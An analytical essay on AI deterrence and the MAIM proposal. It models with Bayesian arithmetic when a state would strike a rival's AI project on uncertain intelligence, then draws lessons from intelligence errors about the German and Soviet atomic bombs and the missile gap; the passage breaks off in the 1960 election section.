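# Misperception, intelligence failure and false alarms in AI deterrence

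## Two ways to misjudge a rival's AI project

AI deterrence is the idea that states could keep one another from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that comes close. The idea borrows from nuclear strategy, but a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while outsiders have to infer the purpose of an AI project's buildings, chips and people. A state may therefore attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

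### The fear of a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because AI systems that do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research better still. Researchers call the runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved much closer, and a few researchers hold that AGI is already here.

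Strategists worry that the first state to build advanced AI might, while it is the only one, design weapons and cyberattacks that its rivals could not counter. In the extreme case, it might neutralise their nuclear deterrent by finding their missile submarines or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage, defined by advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

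Some analysts doubt that the first state to reach AGI would dominate its rivals. If AI progress is pictured as a staircase of capability levels, a state on step 30 might dominate a rival on step 15 but not one on step 29. On this view, dominance depends on the size of the lead, and a rival that can steal the leader's models may never fall far behind. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are also doubtful, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. But they add that if another state believes American AI threatens its survival, it has a reason to act early, whether or not the belief is correct.

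### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the best-known plan for living with this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". The sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

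Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave this way in any case, but they also recommend measures to make the standoff more stable, such as an agreed escalation ladder and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their forecast as a chain of three claims: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone, China therefore resorts to sabotage, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the whole chain about a 25% chance. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) rates preventive war over AGI as unlikely in absolute terms.

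Writers on MAIM use the military terms "pre-emptive" and "preventive" loosely. A pre-emptive attack is launched because the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, for example when enemy crews are fuelling their missiles. A preventive attack is meant to keep a rival from getting a capability it does not yet have. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage", but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as "AI preemption" and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, both phrases describe prevention. The distinction matters because pre-emption relies on signs that an attack is being prepared, while prevention relies on a forecast of what a project will become and what its owner will do with it.

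Under MAD, states threaten retaliation for an attack that both sides can see. MAIM has no such trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja write that rivals disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat, so disruption depends on how rivals judge the project.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing to superintelligence only to the extent that holding back lowers its risk of being sabotaged. Suppose a state that races faces an 80% risk, and a state that sticks to ordinary commercial AI faces a 10% risk. Holding back then cuts the risk by 70 percentage points. If the rival's spies cannot tell the two kinds of project apart and its saboteurs hit both at 80%, holding back gains the target nothing and it may as well race. Harsher sabotage does not help, since it falls equally on both kinds of project. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want states to "distinguish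 between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody cripples a data centre that merely runs consumer services.

The clearest line they offer is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with full autonomy rather than assisting people. Delaney finds this line fuzzy and adds that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear break that would prompt it to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that blurred lines can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This is a fair answer about the state under threat, which may well stay away from a line it cannot locate, but it does little to help the state doing the watching, which still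 has to decide whether a particular project has crossed the line. How much of a project outsiders can observe is also in dispute.

### What each mistake would cost

A false positive means wrongly concluding that a rival has a dangerous capability or is about to get one. A false negative means failing to see that a rival has one or is about to get one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, but American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead, and Washington activates its sabotage plans. In the second, American agencies fail to notice that Chinese researchers have adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

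A false positive leads to an attack on a harmless project, and the victim may retaliate and escalate. In the longer run, a state that is sabotaged while doing nothing dangerous learns that restraint gave it no protection, so it has every reason to hide its next project and to hurry. The result of a false negative is subordination to the rival or, if the rival loses control of its own system, harm to everyone, including the rival's allies. Governments can put rough bounds on the damage from a war because they have fought wars before, but nobody has lived under a rival's superintelligence, and guesses at that loss range from a bearable setback to the end of the state.

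Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to "early or miscalculated escalation", but they blame the race to superintelligence and say the danger would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that the danger predates their proposal, but a doctrine under which rivals stay ready to sabotage each other lets a wrong estimate lead to an attack more quickly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for launching an attack. He repeats a warning he made earlier with two colleagues about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

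### The strike threshold

How sure would a state have to be before a preventive strike made sense? Let p be the probability that the rival's project is dangerous. Let L be the loss the state suffers if the project is dangerous and nobody stops it, C the cost of a strike with retaliation included, and q the chance that the strike succeeds. The possible costs are then:

| | The project is dangerous | The project is harmless |
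|---|---|---|
| The state waits | L | 0 |
| The state strikes | C, plus L if the strike fails | C |

Waiting costs pL on average. Striking costs C in every case, and it also costs L when the project is dangerous and the strike fails, which adds p(1 − q)L on average. Striking is the cheaper course when

C + p(1 − q)L < pL

and this simplifies to

p > C/(qL).

The quantity on the right is the strike threshold, the probability of danger above which a decision-maker would judge an attack worth its cost. The threshold rises with the cost of the strike and falls with the strike's chance of success and the size of the loss it would avert. If C is greater than qL, the threshold exceeds 100%, and even certainty about the danger would not justify attacking.

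Patell and Guest derive a threshold of the same form from a game between two states. The threatened state holds back only if p is no greater than the cost of conflict divided by the loss the stronger state would inflict on it, which is the formula above with q set to 1. Their p is narrower, however, because they assume the decisive advantage is coming. It measures only the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time the advantage arrives. An intelligence service has to estimate both the capability and the intention, and it can be wrong about either.

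*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related result for nuclear first strikes, in which a state gains from striking only if the value of the prize exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when a failed strike would bring more destruction and when the chance of disarming the enemy is smaller. Secure retaliatory forces therefore stabilise a nuclear standoff by raising the threshold. The paper's model of an AGI race lacks this deterrent because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and need not fear a second strike. That may be true after somebody has won, but until then a state that considers bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres faces the risk of retaliation like any other attacker, so C stays high.

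### An alarm that is probably false

Besides the threshold, the state needs a value for p, and a warning can badly mislead it about that value. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real AI project.

The base rate is how likely the danger was before the latest evidence arrived. Patell and Guest list what an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to crush its rivals. An adversary that put 50% on the technical possibility, 50% on American success given that possibility, and 20% on hostile use given that success would have a base rate of 5%.

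Suppose this state has a warning system, such as a set of satellites or a team of analysts, that sounds an alarm for 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless, so the system sounds 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. It classifies almost nine in ten projects correctly, yet about seven in ten of its alarms are false, because harmless projects are so much more common.

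The result depends heavily on the base rate. The same alarm would mean only about a 7% chance of danger at a base rate of 1%, and a 67% chance at 20%. So two governments could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. There is no record of earlier superintelligence projects from which to estimate a base rate, and informed people start from different assumptions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which supports a low figure. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which supports a higher one, at least for the countries where those companies work.

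If a strike costs 20 units, succeeds half the time and averts a loss of 100, then C = 20, q = 0.5 and L = 100, and the threshold for striking is 20/(0.5 × 100), or 40%. The alarm has raised the probability of danger only to 30%, so the state waits. If the state expects a loss of 200 instead, the threshold falls to 20% and it strikes, although neither the rival's behaviour nor the evidence has changed. It does so knowing that the alarm is probably false. Even if the state calculates everything correctly, its own figures imply that about seven in ten such strikes would hit a harmless project.

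Better intelligence does not always reduce mistaken attacks, either. The cautious state in the earlier example has a loss of 100 and a threshold of 40%. If its analysts cut their false alarms from 10% of harmless projects to 5%, an alarm means a 46% chance of danger, which is above the threshold. The state will then strike after an alarm instead of waiting, and more than half of its strikes will hit harmless projects.

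### When the loss has no ceiling

Much of the writing on superintelligence describes the loss as one of survival. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful nations to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence", which means a very large L in the formula. If C stays at 20 and q at 0.5, raising L from 200 to 800 lowers the threshold to 5%, which is the base rate. For any larger loss, the state strikes without waiting for an alarm. Once L passes about 3,500, it strikes even if the warning system has raised no alarm, because the chance of danger is still 1.2%, which is above the threshold. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, so any probability of danger is enough for a strike and intelligence no longer affects the decision.

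This argument assumes that C stays fixed as L grows, but it may not. A strike on a nuclear power could itself end in national ruin. Suppose it carries a 5% chance of a war as bad as the loss it is meant to avert. C can then never be less than 5% of L, and with q at 0.5 the threshold cannot fall below 10%, however large L becomes. The threshold can therefore approach zero only if a state believes that its attack carries no appreciable risk of a catastrophe on the same scale. That is easier to believe of covert sabotage than of a missile strike, which is an uncomfortable feature of MAIM's lower rungs. A cyberattack with C at 2 and a one-in-five chance of working would have a threshold of only 10% against a loss of 100, so a 30% alarm would justify it, even though the same alarm did not justify a bombing.

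The disagreement over MAIM is partly about L, the loss from a false negative. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many incremental steps and to arrive unevenly across fields. If so, no single step by a rival threatens total defeat, and the threshold for attacking over any one of them stays high. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States build resilience and counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces. That would reduce the loss an American president has to fear from a false negative.

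### Repeated looking

A state that worries about a rival's AI will check on it more than once, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose a warning system has an error rate of 1% per check, much better than the one above, and checks a harmless project every week. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. If two rivals watch each other this way, the chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm during the year is about 65%. With the 10% error rate of the earlier example, a single watcher is almost certain to get a false alarm within the year and should expect about five.

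Real checks are not independent, because the same analysts read the same sources each week and their errors tend to cluster. This means fewer separate false alarms, but an error that recurs week after week can easily be taken for confirmation.

A second, independent check helps a great deal. In the worked example, the first alarm raised the probability of danger to 30%. Another alarm from an unconnected source with the same error rates would raise it to 77%, while no alarm from that source would lower it to 9%. Either result would settle the decision for a state with a threshold of 20% or 40%. But the state may not have time for a second check. The AI Frontiers essay describes a government that suspects its rival is on the brink of a breakthrough and must either wait for clearer information or attack at once, knowing that the chance to act may pass. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections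 allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time for many more checks. Their critic David Abecassis thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, in which case a weekly check might happen once or twice.

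## The German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1939 to 1949

Within one decade, the United States overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's. During the Second World War, American scientists and generals feared a German bomb that was far from complete. In the summer of 1949, US intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union exploded one that August. Many of the same people worked on both problems.

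### A German lead that did not exist

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which releases energy, in December 1938. In August 1939 the refugee physicist Leo Szilard had Albert Einstein sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible bomb and German research. Washington was slow to act. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission by November 1941. The Manhattan Project, the crash programme to build a bomb, began in August 1942.

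By then American physicists believed they were between six months and three years behind Germany. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, wrote in June 1942 that he did not see how to catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or military action delayed them. The evidence was thin. Americans returning from Europe in 1939 described a large group in Berlin working to separate uranium isotopes, the likeliest route to a bomb. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist whom the Germans had forced out of his Berlin institute, had seen nearly every German expert in the field come and go there. Szilard passed on a third-hand rumour that the Germans already had a chain reaction going, which they did not. According to the Nuclear Museum, the chemist James Conant, who helped direct the American effort, pointed to a British report that Germany had seized a ton of heavy water, a material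 for reactor experiments. None of this showed how far the Germans had come, so the physicists relied on what they knew of German science and industry, both of which were formidable.

In June 1942, the month of Compton's letter, the German uranium committee decided that isotope separation was too difficult for wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, later put the total cost of nuclear research at about 5 million marks, against perhaps 200 or 300 million for rockets. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a miscalculation by the physicist Walther Bothe in January 1941 had already led Germany to rule out graphite for its reactors, leaving it dependent on scarce heavy water. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not find the mistake by reading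 journals.

The American fear of a German bomb did have some basis. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker argues that the German effort was a real weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. The Americans correctly believed that Germany was working on a bomb but misjudged its progress.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and from 1943 its foreign intelligence too, assumed a full-scale German effort until he had positive knowledge to the contrary. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous", he wrote in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. His reasoning implies a very low strike threshold. The potential loss from a Nazi bomb was almost unlimited, and striking would do little further harm because the two countries were already at war. British commandos, the Norwegian resistance and American aircraft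 all attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water after the Germans had stopped trying to build a bomb in time for the war.

### What Alsos found

In late 1943 Groves's organisation launched the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe in search of German research. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally, became its scientific chief in May 1944. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him.

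Alsos entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to say anything useful. Alsos instead learned how far the German project had got from their papers, most of them ordinary gossip between colleagues that nobody had thought to classify. In August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor, and they had not separated any significant amount of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. According to Houghton, Goudsmit judged that they were where the Americans had been in 1940.

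Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime science, was convinced, and told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that there would be no German bomb even if the war lasted another two years. Groves wrote only that the papers tended to confirm a German lag. In December an American agent, the former baseball player Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to kill Heisenberg if a German bomb seemed close. Berg could not follow the theory in the lecture, but he talked to Heisenberg after a dinner that evening, judged that there was no danger, and let him live. The decision on whether to carry out a small preventive strike therefore rested on one man's impression of a conversation. The last American fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945, when Allied troops captured most of Germany's uranium.

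### Why the project went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says that soon after he arrived in early 1944, the size of the American effort persuaded him that Germany could not match it. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut to the bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up long before, resigned, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

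Few others asked whether to stop. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) says that colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying, because they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He also recalls Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. A false positive had started the project, but the project had acquired other purposes by the time Alsos corrected the error.

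Alsos continued too, with more staff and a new aim of keeping German uranium and physicists out of Soviet hands. One German uranium plant stood at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Soviet army would arrive first. On 15 March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers dropped 1,684 tons of explosives and incendiaries on the plant to limit the future nuclear capability of the Soviet Union, then an American ally. A simultaneous raid on the German army headquarters at Zossen disguised this purpose.

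The bombing of the plant achieved less than photographs of the wreckage suggested. By June 1945, Nikolaus Riehl of Auergesellschaft, which owned the plant, had left for the Soviet Union with six co-workers (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Within about a year they were producing uranium at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

### Four years early

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945. The job of forecasting the result fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates in what became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). An estimate, in this trade, is a written judgment about something that the service cannot observe directly. The American estimates of the first Soviet bomb ran as follows:

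| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that three years of analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate. The last forecast was issued on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, about ten months before the earliest date forecast and almost four years before the date considered most probable.

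Washington found out because the Air Force had been building a system since 1947 to detect foreign nuclear tests. According to Burr's (2009) introduction to the declassified records, weather planes flew regular routes over the North Pacific with paper filters that trapped radioactive dust. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that set off the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 earlier alerts.

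Given that record, it was sensible to suspect another false alarm at first. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, but also included volcanoes and gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford. Further checks settled the matter. More flights collected more dust, and the British sent up planes when the air mass passed north of Scotland. The Navy found fission products in rainwater. A private laboratory and Los Alamos analysed the debris separately and reached the same answer, and meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, twenty days after the original flight.

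The forecasters were not involved in this work. In a letter dated 20 September, Bush and other senior scientists endorsed the finding. The same day, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

At a closed hearing in October, the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", measuring from the earliest date it had considered possible. The committee's chairman then read out the date it had considered most probable, and one senator called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate". Forecasters who give two dates that far apart can defend their estimate whatever happens, but American defence planners had prepared for a Soviet bomb in 1953.

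### Why the forecasters missed it

The largest error was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. Analysts had concluded that scarcity would hold the programme back, because the United States and Britain had bought up the world's rich ores and restricted exports of processing equipment, and prewar geological surveys showed only poor ore in the Soviet Union. Some observers of Chinese AI similarly expected a shortage of chips to hold it back, before the company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

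The analysts had a good clue to the scale of the Soviet program. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The entire United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In 1947 a source at the plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal. In June 1947 the analysts calculated that the calcium was enough for two large plutonium reactors, but that the known Soviet ore was not. They trusted the ore figure and concluded that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor. Assuming that the Soviets would progress from there at the American pace, they judged that the Soviets could not have a bomb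 before January 1950, which turned out to be four months after the first Soviet test.

Better evidence did not change the estimated date either. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, noted that the July 1949 estimate was the first to support earlier educated guesses with reliable intelligence. The agencies now had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and signs of a completed plant for extracting plutonium. They acknowledged that they might be wrong about the plant, or that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, and kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

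The forecasters also took no account of spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design of the American bomb to Moscow, and Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, their first test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, within the range the CIA gave in 1946. Ignorance of the spies may therefore explain much of the gap between that first estimate and the actual test, but not why later estimates moved towards 1953. In July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

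After the war, nobody was clearly in charge of atomic intelligence. Groves had controlled its collection and analysis during the war, but the government then dismantled much of the organisation and scattered the work across several agencies. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which poor intelligence produced reassuring forecasts, which removed any urgency about improving the intelligence.

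American officials had long disagreed about how quickly another country could build a bomb. Bush and Conant told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In 1945 Groves expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty, because he thought it lacked both the ore and the industry. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. Bush and Conant's forecast was much more accurate, but it did not rest on better information about the Soviet Union. They assumed that a country with good physicists and strong industry would build a bomb if it could, and the same assumption had misled American scientists about Germany. It holds only when the government decides to fund the attempt, as Stalin did.

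### Talk of preventive war

While the American monopoly lasted, some officials argued for using it to prevent a Soviet bomb. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Such calls grew louder after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War in June 1950. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Within days Major General Orvil Anderson, commander of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if given the order. The administration disowned Matthews, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

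The objections to preventive war were practical as well as moral. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a military study of an atomic offensive against the Soviet Union, called the bomb a major element of Allied strength but predicted that using it would provoke the strongest retaliation the Soviets could manage and complicate the peace. NSC 68, the secret policy review of April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require war at the most favourable moment, but the security policy he approved in January 1955 rejected preventive war.

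### Would an accurate estimate have made war more likely?

One argument holds that the CIA's mistaken forecast of the first Soviet bomb kept relations calmer for a few years. If the CIA had told Truman in 1948 that the bomb was a year away, the warning would have set a deadline. Attacking the Soviet Union was about to become much more dangerous, so anyone who favoured a strike could have said that it was now or never. The warning would also have come during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when tensions were already high. The CIA's main message in those years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury credits that message with restraining Western reactions. Policymakers would have been harder to persuade of this if they had also been told that a Soviet bomb was imminent.

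The surprise also did harm, however. The shock of the test helped produce NSC 68, which called for massive military spending, and the loudest demands for preventive war came over the next year. Burr also reports that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. If Washington had expected the bomb, it might have rearmed earlier and more steadily, and Stalin might have been more cautious about Korea.

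The autumn of 1949 offers a partial test, because the American government then had accurate knowledge and did not attack. The opportunity to attack had not really closed, since the Soviet Union would have only a handful of deliverable weapons even by the end of 1951. But American officers did not know this, which weakens the evidence. Air Force intelligence reported in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States, and fear of retaliation may have deterred the government when it would not have a year earlier.

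Even so, an accurate forecast would probably have brought the arms build-up forward rather than started a war. Most of the reasons for rejecting an attack, such as the small American stockpile and the Soviet army's hold over Europe, were at least as strong in 1948. An accurate date would also have settled only the question of Soviet capability, and the CIA was already reassuring Truman about Stalin's intentions.

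## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came, but they then overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build missiles to carry such bombs. From 1957 they forecast that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In mid-1961 it had four ICBM launchers. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

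### Sputnik and the number 500

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. As David (2020) observes in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, the United States had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, which gave officials a reason to assume the worst about the next one. In November the Gaither committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed, warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground and leave it unable to retaliate. The report was secret, but its conclusions reached the press within weeks.

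The forecasts of Soviet missile numbers grew out of an earlier scare about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. The analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from wartime German photographs. They assumed two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and a second factory to come, and forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The forecast seemed right because it matched the number of bombers that the Soviets would need to attack the United States, according to American targeting studies.

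Edward Proctor, who ran the CIA's economic analysis of Soviet forces, checked this forecast against the bombers' tail numbers. The Air Force believed that the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. Photographs showed planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making five at a time, and the forecast was about double what it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Sputnik ended the argument, because everyone could now agree that the Soviets were building missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially kept its figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

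### What the factories could build

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the formal joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. In a special estimate of December 1957, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They wrote that it could probably have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

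*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* repeated the figures of 100 and 500 missiles in August 1958. A footnote said both numbers were arbitrary, chosen to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that neither was an estimate of what the Soviets would need or have. The paper also acknowledged having no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. These caveats did not circulate widely. Strategists at RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, had seen only forecasts of 500, and thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles.

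Analysts could not see how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, so they calculated the maximum number the country could deploy with its factories. In the 1940s, American analysts had set the maximum for Soviet atomic bombs too low because they did not know about the uranium in the Urals. The maximum for missiles may have been about right, but the Soviets chose to deploy far fewer. Their first ICBM, the SS-6, was huge, needed massive support facilities, and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Estimating what a rival has trained by counting its AI chips has the same weakness, because the rival may have trained less than its chips allow.

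The small number of Soviet missile tests was an early sign that the forecast was wrong. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before troops could rely on it. He reasoned that if the Soviets were about to deploy 100 missiles, they must have flown more than six. He and Senator Stuart Symington, his former boss, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that Dulles's own staff were misleading him. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was right that the test count contradicted the forecast, but he trusted the forecast, much as the analysts of 1947 had trusted their ore figures over the calcium evidence.

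Dulles's staff gradually came to think that the forecast was wrong. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts learned that the Soviets had carried out 15 tests since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. From then on the agencies tried to forecast what the Soviets intended to build, and counted missiles on launchers.

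But the agencies also had to infer Soviet intentions. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved in February 1960, relied partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented because he believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", and he forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963. The next estimate, in August, drew so many dissents that it included three alternative Soviet programmes, and each agency endorsed the one it preferred. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) set out what these programmes had implied for mid-1961. The table gives the successive estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, when the true number was four. The 10–25 in the last row refers to September.

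| Date of the estimate | Air Force | CIA | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 185 | 140–200 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| June 1961 | At least 120 | 50–100 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | About 50 | 10–25 | 10–25 |

The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force, which would justify more American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy were competing with it for money, so they had an interest in low estimates. At the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados passed on a kinder explanation for their low figures from a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, which was that the older services took a more mature view. Kaplan called that "kind of nonsense" and added that people had discounted the low figures because of the two services' interest in them.

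Whatever his motives, the Army's intelligence chief had an argument. In a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, he objected that his colleagues were dismissing direct evidence as insufficient when much of it pointed to an absence of missiles. He wrote, correctly, that ignoring this evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

### The 1960 election

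*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* put the most critical years of the gap at 1960 to 1964. Kennedy and other Democrats were working from leaked figures, usually the Air Force's, and knew nothing of the U-2 spy plane. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap because the agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. It sounded as if the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to suit itself, and senators cross-examined Dulles about it for an afternoon.

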